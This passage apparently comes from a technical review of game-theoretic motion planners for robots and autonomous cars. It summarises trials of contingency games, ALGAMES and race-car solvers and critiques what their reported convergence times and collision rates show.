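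A wheeled robot planned its motion with contingency games, solved 20 times a second, in a test where it was not allowed to share a certain region with another robot. Without the contingency game, the robot drove straight into the region and broke the rule when the other robot arrived. With it, the robot approached a neighbouring region first, then reached its target sooner once the other robot had left. In a highway simulation, a standard controller with a short horizon merged in front of a faster car and forced it to brake, while the contingency game with the same horizon kept the car in its lane. The standard controller did not anticipate the other driver's intent, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from branching and how much from prediction.

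### Trials on robots and in simulated traffic

In the 2019 trial with two people, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues report that the solver reliably converged in under 50 milliseconds, a fifth of the time available, but they don't say how many runs they did. The people did not follow the paths the solver predicted. When one of them made an unexpected sharp right turn, the robot kept further to the right than planned before turning left to keep its distance. So fast replanning can make up for wrong predictions. But the robot only had a model of what the people wanted, and without their actual cost functions nobody can check whether the three were at an equilibrium.

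Le Cleac'h and colleagues simulated 100 runs of a three-car merge with noisy dynamics, where ALGAMES updated its plan 69 times a second on average. The mean update time was 14 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 72 milliseconds. Given those figures, at least one update must have taken more than a third of a second, during which a car at 20 m/s travels about 7 metres. The slowest updates matter most for safety, and the average rate is a poor guide to how long they take.

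Another experiment compared ALGAMES with a planner that assumes every other car will keep its speed and direction. A car had to join a crowded highway from 100 different starting states. With ALGAMES, it merged between the other cars in 96% of runs. With the simpler planner, it waited for all of them to pass in 85% of runs. This is good evidence for modelling the interaction between cars, but it doesn't show how many of the solves in the successful ALGAMES runs converged.

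The 2026 race-car trials were a harder test of the solvers. CPS took 120 milliseconds per plan on average and controlled up to six cars. The inertia-corrected solver, also by Zhang and Tsiotras, typically took under 130 milliseconds for four. In both trials, simpler controllers running 100 times a second kept each car on its planned path. The cars overtook each other and, in the four-car trial, raced side by side and avoided collisions. Neither paper reports how often the solver converged on the hardware, or how often its answers passed the curvature test there. A car can keep following an older plan for a few tenths of a second after a failed solve, so a clean lap doesn't rule out failures. Since a single planner computed the paths for all the cars, these trials could not produce the disagreements that arise when each car plans for itself.

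The driver simulator by Khakpour and colleagues most clearly shows that good behaviour and convergence are separate. Their game can have several equilibria with different passing orders, and they note that the solver's starting guess affects which one it reaches. In their calibration, the starting guess for each solve has every car drive to its destination as if the others weren't there. In recorded cases where one car waited for another, the model got the passing order right for 7 of 8 pairs, which is encouraging but compatible with a true rate as low as 47%.

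Khakpour and colleagues then built 93 tight conflicts from 12 recorded pairs of cars, shifting one car so that both would arrive at the crossing point within two seconds of each other. The solver controlled both cars, planning 5 seconds ahead and solving the game again every half second. At first, 43% of the conflicts ended in a collision. Giving more weight to avoiding conflicts cut this to 12%. They attribute the remaining collisions to the penalty for contact, which was so low that touching the other car added less to a car's cost than braking did. Those collisions therefore came from the cost function, and a solver that converged perfectly would have reproduced them. A stiffer penalty, together with a higher weight on smooth steering, removed every collision. On the recorded traffic, the stiffer penalty did not change prediction accuracy, but more solves hit the 50-iteration limit before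 converging.
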